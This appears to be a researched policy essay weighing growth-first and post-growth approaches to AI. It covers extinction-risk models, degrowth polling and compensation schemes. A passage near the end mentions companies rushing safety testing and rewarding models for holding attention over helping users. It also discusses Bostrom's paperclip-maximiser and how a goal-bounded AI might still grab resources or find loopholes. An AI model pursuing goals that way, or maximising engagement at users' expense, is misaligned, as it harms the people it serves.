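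The two also disagree about wages because they look at different workers. According to a report by the American Enterprise Institute, average hourly pay in the US nearly kept up with productivity between 1948 and 2022, rising 3.9-fold while productivity rose 4.1-fold. But the same report found that median hourly pay grew by 50% from 1973 to 2022, while productivity grew by 111%. The typical worker gained from growth, but much less than if pay had risen in the "virtual lockstep" with productivity that Burn-Murdoch describes.

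### Does more income make people happier?

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that Americans had not become happier as their country grew richer, and researchers have argued about this ever since. Burn-Murdoch cites a 2026 study in which Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik reconsider American data from 1959 to 2008. Average life satisfaction barely changed in that period, but people said they were doing better than in the past.

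One explanation is that people got used to higher incomes and really were no happier. Another is that their idea of the best possible life improved, so that a rating of 7 out of 10 described a better life in 2008 than in 1959. Prati and Senik think the truth is probably in between, but say they haven't shown which process is at work. Their data cover one country and stop in 2008, before a decline in Americans' mental health. The data weaken the claim that growth did nothing for Americans' happiness, but don't show that it did as much as Burn-Murdoch suggests.

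Comparisons between countries suggest that income matters less to wellbeing as it rises. Lant Pritchett, whom Burn-Murdoch cites in favour of growth, found that the link between GDP per person and wellbeing is much weaker once GDP per person reaches around $27,000, well below the American level. Parrique says the link disappears above a threshold, but in the passage he quotes, Pritchett says only that it falls "to a much lower level".

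Growth may still improve society in other ways. Across 166 countries, Timothy Besley and colleagues found that people who had lived through faster growth trusted their governments more, but found no effect on how much people trusted one another. This supports Friedman's claim that growth strengthens democratic institutions, but gives less support to his claim that it makes people more tolerant.

Cowen concedes to critics that someone who cares only about happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. He thinks the case becomes compelling for people who also value creativity, discovery and beauty. This makes his argument harder to test with life-satisfaction surveys and less likely to persuade voters who care mainly about secure work.

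### What AI adds to the case

The growth-first case for AI also assumes that AI will raise growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a lasting acceleration possible, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do, to slow it down. Today's desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes from Jones's essay that the effect on total growth will be modest for some time, however fast AI improves.

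In *AI Will Not Supercharge GDP* (2025), Adair Turner, a former chairman of the UK's financial regulator, expects AI to feed zero-sum competition and to bring benefits that GDP doesn't measure. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage. His doubts about GDP growth apply even if AI is highly capable, so rapid progress in AI since he wrote doesn't settle whether he is right.

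Faster growth could ease government debt. Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economy growing 7% a year doubles every decade, and that most governments' budget problems disappear at that rate. A smaller increase in growth would also help. If a country owes as much as it produces in a year and borrows nothing more, 25 years of 2% growth cuts its debt to 61% of GDP, and 3.5% growth cuts it to 42%. Cato Institute's *AI Can Hugely Improve Our Lives* presents strong growth as the only realistic way to save today's welfare states, which use current taxes to pay for pensions and health care.

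The same article warns against assuming that AI will help public finances automatically, partly because governments raise much of their money from wages. If owners keep the whole gain from AI, wage taxes bring in nothing extra, and governments would have to tax capital income to benefit. In *Growth dependence is an unsustainable design choice*, Hans Stegeman of Triodos Bank argues instead that countries should redesign pensions and welfare so that they don't need growth, since ageing and environmental limits make it unreliable. The bank has publicly committed itself to post-growth ideas, so he is defending its position as well as his own.

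Rivalry with China is a separate argument, although politicians often combine the two. The argument is that economic and technological strength brings power and a country that slows down alone falls behind, so the US should not slow down. Susskind traces the modern pursuit of growth to similar reasoning in the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders treated growth rates as a sign of who was winning. Such a contest depends on each country's strength relative to the other, so if both speed up equally, neither gains an advantage and both take on whatever extra risks come with speed. The argument therefore supports staying level with a rival, which a joint agreement to slow down could also achieve if both sides kept to it.

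The most direct benefit is in medicine. AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could speed up the search for treatments. People value extra years of life even when they already have plenty of money, and this matters a great deal when growth comes with a risk of catastrophe.

### How much danger is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% chance that everybody dies. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the results help show what the answer depends on but shouldn't be used to set policy.

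The rule is to continue while the gain from another year of growth exceeds the expected loss of life:

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

For an average American, a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about 6 times annual consumption of about $40,000. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain from AI, so society should use it. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, so society should never start using it.

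As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more compared with extra consumption. With a 1% risk, society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones represents by γ, the mathematical equivalent of *e* in the Atkinson measure. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3, each adds a quarter as much as the one before.

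| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In the middle row, γ = 2 and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes about 4.5 years if consumption grows 10% a year.

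So a society that accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction at γ = 1 should accept only a 4% chance at γ = 2. Jones thinks γ = 1 gives unappealing answers and uses a second model to show why. In this model, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI, and the table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
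|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and people in a rich country are already fairly close to it. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more, since it gives people longer lives rather than more goods. But that is a generous assumption, equivalent to doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

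Cowen's premise about future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more generations enjoy longer lives. Part of that increase comes from assuming that births continue at the same rate, so the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling people's lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

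Jones also lists reasons for more caution. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, though many would consider extinction much worse. It also leaves out safety research, which could lower the risk and make it best to wait. The AI company leaders who called for a slower pace in September 2026 made that kind of argument, which is compatible with wanting the growth later.

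### Who has to share in the growth?

All these arguments depend on who gets the extra income. Cowen assumes that a much richer society is better for nearly everyone, and Friedman's argument requires most people to gain. Burn-Murdoch relies on evidence that the poor kept their share in the past. In Growiec and colleagues' model of full automation, income goes to the owners of physical capital unless governments redistribute it. A growth-first government might then need large transfers to make Cowen's assumption true, even if they slowed growth somewhat, and he opposes that kind of redistribution.

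Jones's model illustrates the problem because everyone in it is identical and gains equally. He notes that poorer people would accept more risk for growth. Applied to individuals, with γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, his formula implies that someone who consumes half the average would want about 11 years of AI use and accept an 11% chance of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average would want no AI use.

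That is true only if both of them share in the growth. With a 1% yearly risk, AI is worth it to the average person only if her own consumption rises by more than 6% a year, whatever happens to GDP. The economists forecast that rapid AI progress would raise the median household's income growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year compared with slow progress. For a household with average consumption, that gain would justify a yearly risk of about one in 2,000, unless AI also helped its members live longer.

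## What would AI policy without a growth goal look like, and do people support it?

Growth-first thinkers disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth, but they all see growth as a benefit. Post-growth economists doubt that rich countries need more of it, and degrowth supporters want those countries to deliberately cut some kinds of production.

Critics have called degrowth a centrally planned recession or "eco-austerity". *Defining degrowth* (Parrique, 2025) treats these descriptions as misunderstandings and builds a stricter definition from 115 earlier ones. The critics have a point, since a country that produces less usually earns less. Supporters answer that a country could choose what to cut, share out the remaining work and provide housing and health care publicly, whereas a recession hits whoever loses their job.

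### Why a growth-driven economy might build dangerous AI

AI researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the difficulty of getting AI systems to act as people intend. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that economies have a similar problem. If an economy rewards growth and profit even where they harm people or nature, they say, the AI its companies build will serve those goals too.

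Their safety argument is that Google, OpenAI and their rivals gain from releasing a capable model first, so each has a reason to shorten its testing. Altman's remark in September 2026 that safety work has significant costs fits this argument, because a company that does this work alone may fall behind.

On inequality, they quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames the capitalist system rather than the technology. They add that poorer countries supply minerals and low-paid data work for AI while a few companies in rich countries keep most of the value. But by the logic of Growiec and colleagues' model, an economy without growth would also be unequal if machines did most of the work and few people owned them.

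Their environmental argument relies on the rebound effect. If AI helps a factory use less energy per car, cars get cheaper and people buy more of them, so total energy use may not fall. To keep total resource use constant, a country has to cut the resources used per dollar of output about as fast as output grows. At 2% growth, that is a cut of about 2% a year. At 18%, the rate in Korinek's model, which O'Neill and colleagues cite, the cut is more than 15% a year, which no country could plausibly sustain with current technology. But in Acemoglu's estimate, which they also cite, AI adds only about 0.12 percentage points of growth a year, which would matter little for the environment. The economists' median forecast for rapid AI progress, 3.5% growth, falls in between.

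O'Neill and colleagues aim much of their criticism at "effective accelerationism", a Silicon Valley movement that wants fast, unconstrained, market-led technological development. That criticism doesn't address the views of growth-first economists such as Susskind, who wants governments to steer technology with taxes, subsidies and rules.

### Enough in place of as much as possible

Their alternative starts with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum requirements at once without pushing any to an extreme. A government that maximised GDP would approve any data centre that added to output, while a satisficing government would ask whether people had enough income, health care and secure work, and whether the country was within its limits for water and emissions. It would turn down a profitable data centre that broke the water limit, however much tax revenue the centre would raise.

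The Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth, is their guide to these requirements. Its inner ring marks social minimums such as health, education and employment, and its outer ring marks ecological limits such as those on climate change and water use. A country should stay between the two. O'Neill and Felix Creutzig have sketched a hypothetical scenario in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. Precision farming reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution, while data centres use more water and add to carbon emissions. GDP could rise in this scenario, so a government with a growth target would call it a success despite the five kinds of damage that a government using the Doughnut would see.

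The Doughnut has no rule for choosing between options that each break a different limit. Governments will often face that choice, because humanity already exceeds seven of the nine planetary boundaries while billions of people can't meet their essential needs.

To limit AI's use of resources, O'Neill and colleagues suggest caps and taxes. A cap fixes a quantity, such as data centres' electricity use or the amount of computing (a "compute budget"), and lets the price adjust. A tax on environmental damage fixes the price and lets users decide how much to buy. A cap stops the rebound effect more reliably, because cheaper AI can't push energy use above it. But it can also block uses that are worth more than the damage they do, unless the government auctions permits or gives them to the most valuable uses.

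They would also change who controls the companies. The main AI laboratories could become not-for-profit bodies with collective ownership, or governments could nationalise them or create a joint institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. However, the cost of training may make a not-for-profit structure hard to keep. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money.

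The social critic Ivan Illich distinguished tools that people control from tools that make them dependent. Following him, O'Neill and colleagues prefer "tool AI" (specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems) to agents that make decisions for people. They point to the "scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without acting in it. An insurance clerk could ask such a tool whether a claim fits the policy, but she would settle the claim herself.

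O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee to a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs. They think a basic income would provide security but might leave a "meaning vacuum". In their proposal, AI's productivity gains would pay for work that society needs and markets undervalue, such as mental health support, environmental restoration and education. AI would take over dull and dangerous tasks, leaving people the creative and caring ones. They don't rule out a basic income, which degrowth researchers propose more often than any other policy, including shorter working hours and a job guarantee.

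### Does AI take the jobs that people dislike?

O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations to see which kinds of work AI is likely to affect. They scored how good each job was using a survey of 2.7 million people that the pay-data company Payscale ran between 2013 and 2015. Each score is the average of the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place. They then compared the scores with two estimates of exposure to automation, by Frey and Osborne (2013) and Eloundou and colleagues (2023).

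With the 2013 estimates, the most exposed occupations scored about 17 points out of 100 lower on job satisfaction than the least exposed, and exposure accounted for 27% of the variation between occupations. With the 2023 estimates, the most exposed scored about 5 points higher, but exposure accounted for only 1% of the variation. AI exposure therefore no longer falls mainly on unsatisfying jobs, and it is now almost unrelated to job satisfaction.

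The two estimates also measure different things. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over a whole occupation, while Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of its tasks that a language model, with suitable software, could help people do in half the time. A teacher who marks essays twice as fast counts as exposed in the 2023 data, but she may keep her job and enjoy it more. The satisfaction scores are also more than ten years old. Still, the comparison suggests that AI won't reliably take over the work people dislike if governments leave the choice to firms.

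### Can the plan do without growth?

A country can pay for a job guarantee with AI's productivity gains without pursuing growth. It can use higher productivity to produce the same amount with fewer people, and employ the others in public services. Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million a year and earn $60,000 each, and AI then lets 80 of them produce the same $10 million. Firms save $1.2 million a year in wages. Public jobs at $15 an hour for the other 20 would cost about $620,000 a year, so a tax that took roughly half of the saving would cover them.

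In this example the private economy doesn't grow, but GDP still rises by about 6% because statisticians value public services at what they cost. That fits agrowth, which is indifferent to GDP, better than any version of degrowth that aims to reduce GDP. The 20 workers are less well off because they now earn about half their old pay. Paying them the full $60,000 would use up the entire saving and leave firms with no reason to adopt AI.

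So the guarantee depends on productivity gains and the government's ability to tax them, but other parts of the plan would make those gains smaller. In Growiec and colleagues' model, output grows much less when AI is only a tool than when it can do essential tasks alone. Caps on computing could reduce the gains further. O'Neill and colleagues don't estimate how much money would be left for the jobs.

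### Can one country cap AI alone?

AI services cross borders easily. If the Netherlands capped the electricity used by its data centres, a Dutch insurer could still use a model running in Norway or Texas. The cap would protect the Dutch power grid and water supply, which may be all that local opponents of data centres want, but the world might use nearly as much computing as before. A cap on the computing that Dutch people and firms use would also cover foreign data centres, but the government could enforce it only if foreign companies reported that use.

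An American cap would have more effect, since several of the leading AI companies are American, but it would conflict with Trump's argument that the US must stay ahead of China. O'Neill and colleagues recognise that AI needs international rules, and want countries to govern it as a global commons, through overlapping institutions at several levels, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom proposed for other shared resources. Ostrom's best-known cases are fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where users can watch one another and all lose if the resource fails. Countries competing for a lead in AI can hide what they are doing more easily, and each may hope to win.

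### Do an economy's goals become its AI's goals?

The argument's boldest claim is that building advanced AI in a growth-driven economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Companies train language models to predict text, and then to give answers that people rate highly and to complete tasks, but none of this training sets national output as a target.

The claim is more convincing as a point about incentives. Pressure for profit can lead a company to test too little, or to reward a model for holding users' attention instead of helping them. But rivalry between governments can have the same effect without any profit motive. The Soviet Union, whose economy had no shareholders, rushed to build nuclear weapons. A post-growth country that feared a rival's AI would be under similar pressure.

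O'Neill and colleagues also expect satisficing to make AI itself safer. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They suggest that an AI with the task of getting humanity into the Doughnut would be much less likely to cause a disaster.

Giving an AI a limited target removes one source of danger, but Bostrom argued that it isn't enough. An AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips might keep using resources to recount them and guard against mistakes. The Doughnut also has a loophole, since a world with far fewer people could more easily give everyone enough without breaking ecological limits. Designers would have to rule out such solutions, and specifying everything an AI must not do is a large part of the original alignment problem.

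O'Neill and colleagues want AI tools that leave people in control, but they also suggest that artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual task, might help societies distribute goods by need instead of by price. AI would prepare the options and citizens would vote on them. The researchers argue that markets serve wants shaped by advertising, and that people often don't recognise what would improve their lives. But if an AI system judged people's needs better than they did, citizens might have little reason to reject its options, and their votes could become a formality.

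### A popular proposal with an unpopular name

Post-growth policies also need public support, and politicians often assume they have little. Krpan, Basso and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Assessing public support for degrowth*, using online samples that matched the UK and US populations by age, gender and ethnicity. Between October and early December 2023, they recruited 6,228 people and kept the 5,454 who passed their attention and quality checks. The survey was about degrowth in general, not AI.

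In the first study, 910 Britons and 941 Americans each rated a full degrowth proposal without a name, as well as eight names without a description. In the second, about 3,600 people each rated one randomly assigned version out of seven, so each percentage comes from around 250 people in a country and could be off by about five or six points. Where the table gives two figures, the first is from the first study.

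| What people rated | Support in the UK | Support in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Full proposal, no name | 81%, 82% | 73%, 72% |
| Full proposal, called "degrowth" | 74% | 68% |
| Full proposal, called "ecosocialism" | 75% | 67% |
| Full proposal, called "wellbeing economy" | 84% | 72% |
| "Degrowth", no description | 26%, 20% | 28%, 13% |

When the name "degrowth" was added to the proposal, support was about 8 points lower in the UK, slightly more than chance would easily explain, and 4 points lower in the US, which could be due to chance. Support was broad but mild, averaging 5.0 to 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat support".

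Part of the proposal's appeal may lie in how it describes degrowth. The text, which Sundial Press quotes in abridged form, has rich countries scale down "harmful and non-essential" production to meet ecological goals. Everyone would have access to public services, affordable housing, gainful employment and living wages. Control of the economy would gradually become more democratic, and poorer countries would be free from "patterns of appropriation". Few people would defend harmful production or oppose living wages. Respondents gave one rating to the whole package, so the answers don't show whether people liked the cuts in production or accepted them to get the other benefits.

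Neither the quoted passages nor the researchers' own summaries mention a loss of income for ordinary households. Hickel, one of the researchers, lists the proposal's contents in *How popular is ecosocialist transformation?*, and only the rich lose purchasing power. LSE's *First comprehensive investigation shows large support for core ideas of ‘degrowth’* (2025) suggests that people who see only the word "degrowth" may imagine their income falling. If so, the full proposal may be popular partly because it distracts them from that cost. The researchers conclude that people overcome their dislike of the word once they understand the idea, but respondents who haven't read about its likely cost don't fully understand it.

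Richer people were no less supportive than poorer ones. LSE presents this as evidence that degrowth does not alienate high earners, but it could also mean that they did not expect to pay for it.

An attractive name can draw wide support on its own. According to Hickel, 51% of Britons in one study and 81% in another supported a "well-being economy" without any description. The higher figure matches support for the full proposal. However, the 30-point gap between two studies by the same researchers is a reason to be cautious about support for the name alone. Support for the full proposal hardly differed between the studies, so people do seem to have responded to its content.

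### What if people have to pay?

The choice experiment by O'Dell and colleagues offered policy packages that combined tax rises with a shorter working week, limits on fossil fuels, limits on advertising for high-emission products, wider access to free public health insurance and deeper cuts in emissions. Over eight choices, 54% of respondents never chose current policy, and 13% always did. On average, respondents preferred a 28-hour week to a 35-hour one, health insurance for everyone to a partial expansion, an annual cap on fossil fuel production to a ban on new extraction, and smaller tax rises to larger ones.

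A statistical model sorted respondents into three groups. The largest (61%) wanted shorter hours, universal health insurance and a fossil fuel cap. The second (21%) supported the cap but showed no clear interest in the social policies, and the third (18%) preferred current policy. People in the largest group had higher incomes and more stable jobs than those in the second. O'Dell and colleagues suggest that working less for the same pay may look like a luxury to people without steady work. If so, the people most exposed to disruption may be among the hardest to persuade to support such policies.

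Half the respondents read that rich countries need to transform their economies by reducing consumption and production while expanding social support, and the other half read a neutral introduction. The first text slightly raised support for universal health insurance and made no clear difference to anything else. This result supports Krpan and colleagues' view that people object less to degrowth's ideas than to its name.

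However, the stated cost was low. Read literally, the cards described a 1% to 5% increase in a household's income tax bill, or $60 to $300 a year for a household that pays $6,000. If respondents took the figures as a share of their income, a household earning $60,000 would pay $600 to $3,000 more. On the cards, salaries also stayed the same. A 28-hour week is 30% shorter than a 40-hour one, so workers would need to produce 43% more per hour to keep output the same. AI may make that possible in some offices, but respondents didn't have to consider what would happen if it didn't.

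O'Dell and colleagues planned to report how much people would pay for each policy but dropped the figures after reviewers objected, partly because such estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar decisions. Their sample was older, whiter and better educated than the population. They excluded 270 people who failed both comprehension checks, so the results come from relatively attentive respondents.

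### Environment or growth?

Most polls on limiting growth set growth against the environment. McNeil and Barnes (2025) surveyed 2,051 people in the UK and found that most would put the environment first. The largest groups they identified were moderate environmentalists (37%), people who moderately favoured the economy (20%) and strong environmentalists (19%). Only 9% had extreme pro-growth views. Highlighting a possible conflict between the two goals had only a limited effect on support for environmental protection.

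This might suggest that people still support limits on growth when the costs are mentioned, but telling people that a trade-off exists is a much weaker test than telling them how much it would cost their household. The Green Economy Coalition's *Global Green Attitudes Survey 2025* (2025) found that people's willingness to make trade-offs for sustainability had held steady since 2024, except that they had become slightly less willing to make trade-offs affecting their own finances.

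Other British polls give mixed results. City AM's *UK voters want ministers to prioritise growth over net zero, poll finds* reports that 68% of respondents to a Freshwater poll put economic growth before protecting the environment. GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* reports that 47% of Britons and 50% of Americans chose "equal priority" in 2025, up from 1% and 3% in 2017. GlobeScan changed its survey method between those years, which probably explains much of the jump, since opinion rarely moves that far in so many countries at once. Ipsos' *New research finds public support economic growth, but not at any cost* reports that the 1,089 British adults surveyed tended to see growth as good for jobs, pay and public services, but not if it harmed the environment or the redistribution of wealth.

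Kenny's *Environment versus Economy Trade-off Questions* gives a reason to be cautious about polls that ask people to choose between the two. Using British Election Study data, it finds that these questions mainly measure how much people care about the environment, and that this is separate from their wider economic views. Someone who picks "the environment" may still want GDP to grow quickly.

*Views of EU citizens on economic growth and implications for climate policy* (Savin, King and colleagues, 2026) analyses 16,781 answers to a survey run in 13 EU countries between June and August 2024. Respondents said how far they agreed that growth is necessary to pay for environmental protection, pay for health care and pensions, improve life satisfaction and keep the economy stable. About 60% were pro-growth, 32% indifferent and 8% sceptical.

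People in richer and more equal countries tended to support growth less. The pro-growth share was 69% in Spain and 52% in Denmark. Within countries, however, people with higher incomes were more in favour of growth. Views on growth were not clearly linked to concern about the climate or to overall support for climate policies, which suggests that many Europeans don't see growth and environmental protection as conflicting.

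These questions probably overstate support for growth. All four statements are favorable to growth, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements pushes every answer toward supporting it. A supporter of degrowth could also sincerely agree that health care and pensions depend on growth today, since Stegeman and others want to redesign them for that reason.

The table puts the main results side by side.

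| Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you support this proposal (public services, living wages, less harmful production)? | Krpan and colleagues | 81–82% yes in the UK, 72–73% in the US |
| Do you support "degrowth"? | Krpan and colleagues | 20–26% yes in the UK, 13–28% in the US |
| Which of four views on growth and the environment do you hold? | Earlier studies in Spain, the UK and Australia, cited by Savin and colleagues | 50–60% green growth, about 20% agrowth, 10–15% degrowth |
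| Is growth necessary for four good things? | Savin and colleagues | About 60% pro-growth, 32% indifferent, 8% sceptical |
| Growth or the environment? | City AM | 68% growth in the UK |
| Growth, the environment or both equally? | GlobeScan | 47% equally in the UK, 50% in the US |

The most common answers to nearly all of these questions are consistent with each other. A person could want living wages and less pollution, dislike the word "degrowth", and believe that growth pays for her pension. For AI policy, these answers suggest that voters would welcome many of the measures on the post-growth list, but they are little evidence that voters would accept lower incomes to get them.

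### The quarrel over degrowth research

In a 2024 review of 561 studies of degrowth, Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh classed almost 90% as opinion rather than analysis. They found that few used data and fewer still used formal models. Much of the data came from small or unrepresentative cases, and most of the policy advice took little account of existing research on climate policy. They concluded that the more solid studies of public support mostly showed degrowth to be politically infeasible. They argued that earlier reviews were written by supporters looking for encouraging findings. Van den Bergh has his own position to defend, as the leading advocate of agrowth.

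Degrowth researchers can reply that a proposal to change a country's goals needs arguments about values as well as data, so a high share of opinion pieces doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. Standard methods may also fit the subject badly. O'Dell and colleagues point out that choice experiments rest on the assumption that people always want more, which degrowth writers deny. Hickel argues from the 2023 survey that the main obstacle is the power of those who control production and political institutions, not a lack of public support.

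Savin and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their EU survey. They compare its results with an earlier survey of climate policy researchers, of whom only 14% were pro-growth and 35% were sceptical. They think post-growth ideas either have not reached people outside universities or have little chance in politics. They warn that the surveys took place years apart, and that inflation and security worries may have made the public keener on growth in the meantime.

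The complaint about missing analysis also applies to the post-growth case on AI. The main new evidence in O'Neill and colleagues' paper, the comparison of occupations, doesn't test their central claim that AI would be safer in a post-growth economy. They suggest running AI scenarios through models such as COMPASS, which covers the Doughnut's social and ecological limits. That could at least help estimate how much a cap on computing would reduce income.

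## What should AI policy aim at, and how far should the public's view decide?

Voters can want both growth and secure jobs, but a government sometimes has to choose between them, for example when a tax would pay for retraining but slow the spread of AI. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of British MPs and peers, the UK government's approach to AI has focused on the benefits for growth, although it has also taken steps to reduce some risks.

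The table compares six goals that a government could adopt.

| Goal | Sign of success | What it gives up | Sign that the goal is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest growth | GDP per person rises faster | Help for people that slows growth | GDP rises for years while the typical household's income barely moves |
| Growth with compensation | GDP rises and displaced workers end up no worse off | Some growth, because taxes have to pay for the help | Payments never arrive, or people stay worse off even on full pay |
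| Growth weighted towards poorer people | Low incomes rise fastest | Some total output | Poorer people end up with less than faster growth would have given them |
| Steering AI towards tasks that make workers more valuable | Demand for workers and their pay both rise | Output from AI that works alone | Firms use the new tools to cut staff anyway |
| A slower pace | Fewer layoffs, and more people in new jobs | Years of higher income, and earlier medical advances | People don't retrain or move during the extra time |
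| Sufficiency within limits | Everybody has enough, and resource use stays under a ceiling | Income beyond "enough" | Pensions and health care get worse without growth |

Economists already forecast that if AI progresses rapidly, GDP will grow much faster than the typical household's income, which resembles the failure in the top row.

### Winners who could pay

The economist Vilfredo Pareto's strict test counts a change as an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, discuss the conditions under which AI could pass it. Few inventions pass without help for the people who lose, since even electric light took business from candle makers. If a government required every new technology to pass, anyone who stood to lose could block it.

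In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. If AI adds $15,000 a year to the incomes of half the workforce and takes $5,000 from the other half, the change passes, even if the losers earned only $30,000 before and are never compensated. A government that aims only to maximise GDP comes close to applying this test, because it also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

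Supporters of the test reasonably argue that governments make thousands of decisions, and if each one raises total income, most people should win more often than they lose. The tax system can then help those who keep losing, which may cost less than blocking useful technology. But this assumes that losses fall on different people each time. A translator who retrains as a copywriter may lose that work to AI too.

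Critics object that the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the test is either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, nobody loses, so the change already passes Pareto's test. If they don't, a laid-off clerk gains nothing from the fact that they could have paid her.

The winners may also be unable to compensate the losers in full once the cost of collecting the money is counted. Suppose AI raises one person's income by $7,000 and lowers another's by $5,000. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and if raising $1 costs the winner $1.50, full compensation would cost $7,500, more than the winner gained.

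Compensation is even harder across borders. If a firm in Nairobi replaces its clerks with an American AI service, much of the gain goes to shareholders whom Kenya can't tax. Growiec and colleagues account for this in their model by treating part of a country's AI and capital as foreign-owned. They also warn that owners may move capital abroad to escape a tax, so compensation would work better if countries coordinated it. One proposal they review would base companies' payments into a public fund on their sales in each country, which are harder to move than a head office.

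A compensation scheme also has to identify who has lost out. American firms have so far responded to AI mostly by hiring fewer young people, and a 23-year-old who isn't hired has no lost salary for the scheme to replace.

Giving everybody a stake in advance would avoid some of these problems. Under universal basic capital, each person would hold shares in AI companies or a right to part of the income from capital. Korinek and Lockwood, cited by Growiec and colleagues, see this as insurance, because people would own their stake before anyone knew who would gain. Holders must not be able to sell, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. The income would also grow with the capital stock, whereas a guaranteed income that only kept up with inflation would halve relative to average income in 20 years if income per person grew 3.5% a year. But equal shares don't compensate people exactly,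 since the clerk who lost $40,000 a year would get the same dividend as the programmer who gained.

Another option is to give more weight to poorer people's gains. GDP growth weights each person's percentage gain by their income. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 20% of its income. If the richer half's income grows 5% and the poorer half's doesn't grow, GDP rises 4%. If everybody's income grows 3%, GDP rises 3%, so a GDP target favours the first outcome. If each person's percentage gain counts equally, the first outcome scores 2.5% and the second 3%. This corresponds to an inequality aversion of 1 on the Atkinson scale. At an aversion of 2, the poorer half's percentage gains count four times as much as the richer half's, and the scores are 1% and 3%.

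The weights are the weak point of this goal. Estimates of the public's aversion to income inequality range from 0.1 to more than 3, so a government could find a survey to justify almost any weight.

### Choosing which AI to build

Compensation redistributes what a given technology produces. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, think societies should also choose the technology. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) describes a frontier of possible distributions of resources, both with a given technology and across different technological choices. For example, an insurer could buy software that settles claims on its own, and the government could tax the owners to support the clerks. Or the insurer could buy software that helps clerks settle difficult claims, and the clerks might then earn more before any tax.

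Johnson wants technology to raise the productivity of people without much education. In an interview in *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (Edwards, 2025), he complained that "1 or 2 or 10 people" drive the discussion of where technology should go, and called for much wider public debate.

In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Anton Korinek judges whether an innovation is good for workers by asking whether it makes them more productive or replaces them, how much of the value goes to labour, how much demand rises when prices fall, and whether the affected workers are already well-off. A headset that guides a less-skilled worker through a complex repair does well on this test, while self-driving vehicles do badly because they could eliminate millions of driving jobs and offer those drivers little in return.

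Whether AI reduces employment depends on demand as well as on whether it replaces or assists workers. Suppose an assistant lets each of 100 clerks handle twice as many insurance claims. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs only 50 clerks, although the software replaced nobody directly. If cheaper insurance brings in 50% more claims, it needs 75. All 100 clerks keep their jobs only if claims double.

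Korinek suggests that governments could steer AI by lowering taxes on labour, taxing technologies that purely replace workers, and requiring research proposals to assess effects on jobs, and that workers' councils could have a say in what firms buy. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes changing the tests that AI developers compete on, so that they measure how much value a system adds when people work with it. That could shift developers' incentives, but an assistant that doubles a clerk's speed would score well and might still lead firms to employ half as many clerks.

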